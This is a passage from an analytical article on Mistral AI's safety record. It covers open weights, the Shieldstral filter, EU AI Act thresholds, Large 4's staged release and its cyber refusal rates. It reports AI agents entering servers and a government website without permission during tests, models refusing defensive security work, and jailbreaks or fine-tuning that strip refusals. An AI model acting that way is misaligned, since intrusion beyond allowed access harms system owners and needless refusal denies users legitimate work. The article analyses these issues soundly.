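Mensch places much of the responsibility on the businesses and governments that run the models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said of defence customers in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He made a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, in a CNBC interview summarised in Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). Agents "can go and do things that you do not expect", he said, so companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for this purpose.

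There is a good case for this view. A request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from a thief or from the engineer who has to fix it. The organisation running the model usually knows which, but the developer doesn't, so a developer that sets one refusal policy for everybody will block some legitimate work.

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to respond after OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test. They tried using Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the incident and reports an argument by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that open models are essential for cyber defence. Stock also pointed out that nobody can cut off access to weights that are already public.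 A month before the break-in, a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

Mistral also has an older argument for open weights. In a passage 404 Media quoted before the Seoul summit, the company called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI", because institutions and companies could audit them for flaws. This is partly true. Anyone with enough computing power can test Large 3 without asking Mistral, but not Medium 3 or Magistral Medium, whose weights are closed. Even with full access to a model, outsiders can't tell what its developer tested before release or what result would have stopped the launch.

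The argument about responsibility is weakest for malicious users. A criminal who downloads a model becomes the one running it and has no reason to add safeguards. The remaining check is the developer's own assessment before release, which clause I of the pledge requires.

### Mensch on extreme risks

Mensch dismisses many warnings about advanced AI. A month before Mistral signed the pledge, he called the industry's fascination with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) "very religious" and said he didn't believe in it (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*). In June 2026 he accused American companies of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing. According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop competitors from catching up. In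 the CNBC interview that September, he described the US safety debate as "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors".

The charge of negligence has some support. As Constantin notes, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission that month, and Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models got into organisations' real systems during tests. But Anthropic disclosed those cases itself, and the day before the interview OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it did not meet the company's safety standards.

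The worry about regulation is reasonable where compliance is expensive enough to keep small companies out. It applies much less to the Seoul pledge, which let each company choose its own thresholds and carried no penalty. A company that doubts general intelligence will arrive still needs a framework, because severe risks include cyberattacks, which Mensch takes seriously. He told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*.

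### Child safety and Shieldstral

In *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral commits to principles for preventing child sexual abuse in how it develops, deploys and maintains its models, and says that misuse of generative AI is already making such abuse worse. Like a safety framework, the page applies to the whole company and to every stage of a model's life, but it couldn't replace a framework covering weapons or large-scale cyberattacks.

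On 4 August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight, 3-billion-parameter model that checks whether text or images break a content policy. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* (2026) explains that developers write the policy in plain language and can change it without retraining the model. Older filters have a fixed list of harm categories built in.

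A developer gives Shieldstral a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", together with the material to judge. That can be a user's prompt, a model's answer, both together, or an image. Shieldstral computes one raw score for "yes" and one for "no", and converts the pair into a number between 0 and 1:

safety score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The developer then decides how high the number must be before the application blocks the content. Mistral AI reports that Shieldstral matches or outperforms open filters up to seven times its size.

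Shieldstral fits Mensch's position closely, because it leaves the policy and the cutoff to whoever runs the application. It could be very useful to a company that wants to keep its chatbot from producing abuse, but it has no effect on someone who runs a Mistral model without it.

### What Mistral may have sent to Brussels

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Mistral AI signed it the same month.

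Most of the code's safety requirements are in a chapter that, according to the European Commission (2025), covers risks from the most advanced models. Providers of systemic-risk models write a safety and security framework, similar to the one promised in Seoul, and a report on each such model, similar to a system card. They send both to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. They must publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

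Mistral may therefore have written a framework that only regulators have seen. That would be good for safety, but it wouldn't fulfil the Seoul promise. It would also make the lack of a public version harder to excuse, since removing the sensitive parts of a finished document is much easier than writing one.

Whether Mistral has to write these documents depends on whether any of its models counts as a systemic-risk model. The law presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common approximation is:

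operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training then adjusts the model. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula includes only the active ones.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to pass 10^25 |
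|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion |
| Large 3 | 41 billion | 40.7 trillion |
| Large 4 | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion |

Hardware gives a second way to estimate the total for Large 4. Mistral trained it over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, though Mistral's own figure is 3,800. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 3,800 of them at full speed would perform about 4.9 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. Training never runs at full speed, but about 20% of full speed would have been enough to pass the threshold, and large training runs often reach 30% or more. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, though an inefficient run could have kept it below. The reinforcement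 learning that Mistral added in October also counts towards the total.

It is harder to tell whether Large 3 reached the threshold. Franzen reports that Mistral used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which are less than half as fast. At 35% of full speed, they would have needed about 110 days to reach 10^25, and the length of the training run isn't public. Mistral AI's governance site classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" without mentioning systemic risk. This suggests that Mistral places it below the threshold, but every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose AI model.

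The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance, which covers Large 2, Medium 3 and the first Magistral models. Large 3 came out after the duties began, and Large 4 came out after the enforcement powers did. If Large 4 is over the threshold, Mistral has to notify the Commission. It could then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most capable, but that argument would fit poorly with how it advertises Large 4.

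### The staged release of Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It described the model, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters, as its largest and most capable to date. People could use the model with moderation through Mistral's service, but could not yet download it. In the launch post, Mistral said it was red-teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities", who had access to a version with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

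This is a clear improvement on the earlier launches. Outsiders tested the model before Mistral released its weights, a step it can't reverse, and they tested a version with fewer safeguards, closer to what an attacker might make from a downloaded copy. But three weeks is short, and Mistral kept training the model during that time, so the version outsiders first tested was not quite the one it released.

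Mistral released the weights on 29 October. The licence permits commercial use, but companies that offer the model as a service need a separate licence from Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four high-end Nvidia chips. That is more hardware than a home computer has, but a business or a well-funded criminal group could easily rent it.

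Mistral also disclosed that Large 4 might be able to help with real attacks, although the model refused attempts on live targets in the traffic that Mistral monitored, according to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*. Mistral said it would keep improving the safeguards, but those improvements won't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Stock presented it as a benefit to customers that nobody can withdraw open weights, and it is one, but nobody can withdraw them from the customers' attackers either.

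Mistral will offer one version, for security testing, only to vetted corporate partners. They may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have explicitly agreed. Mistral has evidently decided that this version is too risky to give to everyone. A framework would set out the criteria for this kind of judgement in advance.

### The 96.6% refusal rate

The main safety result in the release post is a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Mistral reports an average of 96.6% for Large 4 on malicious cyber requests, the highest it measured among open models. It used the cyber-related prompts from three public test sets: JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which contain harmful requests to a chatbot, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks for an agent with tools.

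| Model | Developer | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | Mistral | 97% |
| Large 4 preview | Mistral | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 51% |

None of the earlier launch posts for Mistral's large models had a comparable figure, and an outside group can try to reproduce this one. Large 4 did well, complying with about one harmful request in 29. Its lead over Kimi K3 is small, and the chart doesn't give the number of prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is meaningful. JailbreakBench can be run with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and the chart doesn't show which Mistral did.

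The refusal chart also leaves out the two open models that beat Large 4 in Mistral's chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws. Large 4 scored 51%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 57%. Stock nevertheless told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber".

A harder problem is that attackers can ask for the same things as defenders. Mistral advertised the preview's score of 82% on a test in which a model reproduces a real vulnerability and then patches it. It explained that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Maier (2026) concludes in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, an AI-assisted blog post, that the score partly measures refusal policy rather than skill. Mistral is right that defenders often have to prove a flaw exists before they can fix it, but an attacker could also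 ask a model to reproduce a vulnerability and present the request as defensive work. Openly malicious test prompts don't show how often that would succeed.

Maier also points out that anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and that none of Mistral's refusal figures measures this. For an open model, a test of this may be the most important one missing. Mistral could fine-tune a copy to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker would, and report how much dangerous help the copy then gave.

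The refusal rate also covers only one area of severe risk. It does not show whether Large 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, and it does not cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Mensch's remark about agents doing unexpected things is a good reason to test for loss of control too.

The documentation pages add nothing on these subjects. The preview version lists the model's size, prices and features, and the version online in December gives the licence and a short description of the model's strengths. Neither contains safety results. A fuller account could be in the model card that accompanies the weights, or in a customer download like the one for Large 3. The release post is a partial substitute for a system card, with one set of test results and some description of safeguards.

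### Is Large 4 a frontier model?

Mistral could argue that its models fall outside the pledge's definition of frontier AI. Large 4's general ability gives this defence some support. Maier reports that it ranked tenth of 23 models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and that Mistral's own model card places it behind the leading Chinese open models. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, described the company that August as "still chasing the frontier".

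The defence is weaker for Large 2, which was within a few points of the best models when it came out, and for Large 4 in cybersecurity, where Mistral placed the preview among the top five models in the world. A model can be mediocre overall and still be among the most capable in the one area where it could do serious harm. Independent testing by Artificial Analysis seems to support Mistral's cybersecurity claims, though it also revealed shortcomings in programming, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026).

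Mistral's executives have also argued the opposite. The preview post has a section headed "Frontier performance". Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, was more careful, telling Franzen that the model was "at the frontier of open weight models", which could still put it behind closed ones. Mensch went further, telling the French inquiry that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, and CNBC that the American companies' lead was "not extremely large". In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

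Some of this is marketing, and benchmark rankings are better evidence of what Large 4 can do. But even if none of Mistral's models were at the frontier, the company could have adapted METR's "pre-frontier" example by naming the capabilities that would change its assessment and the tests it would use to detect them.
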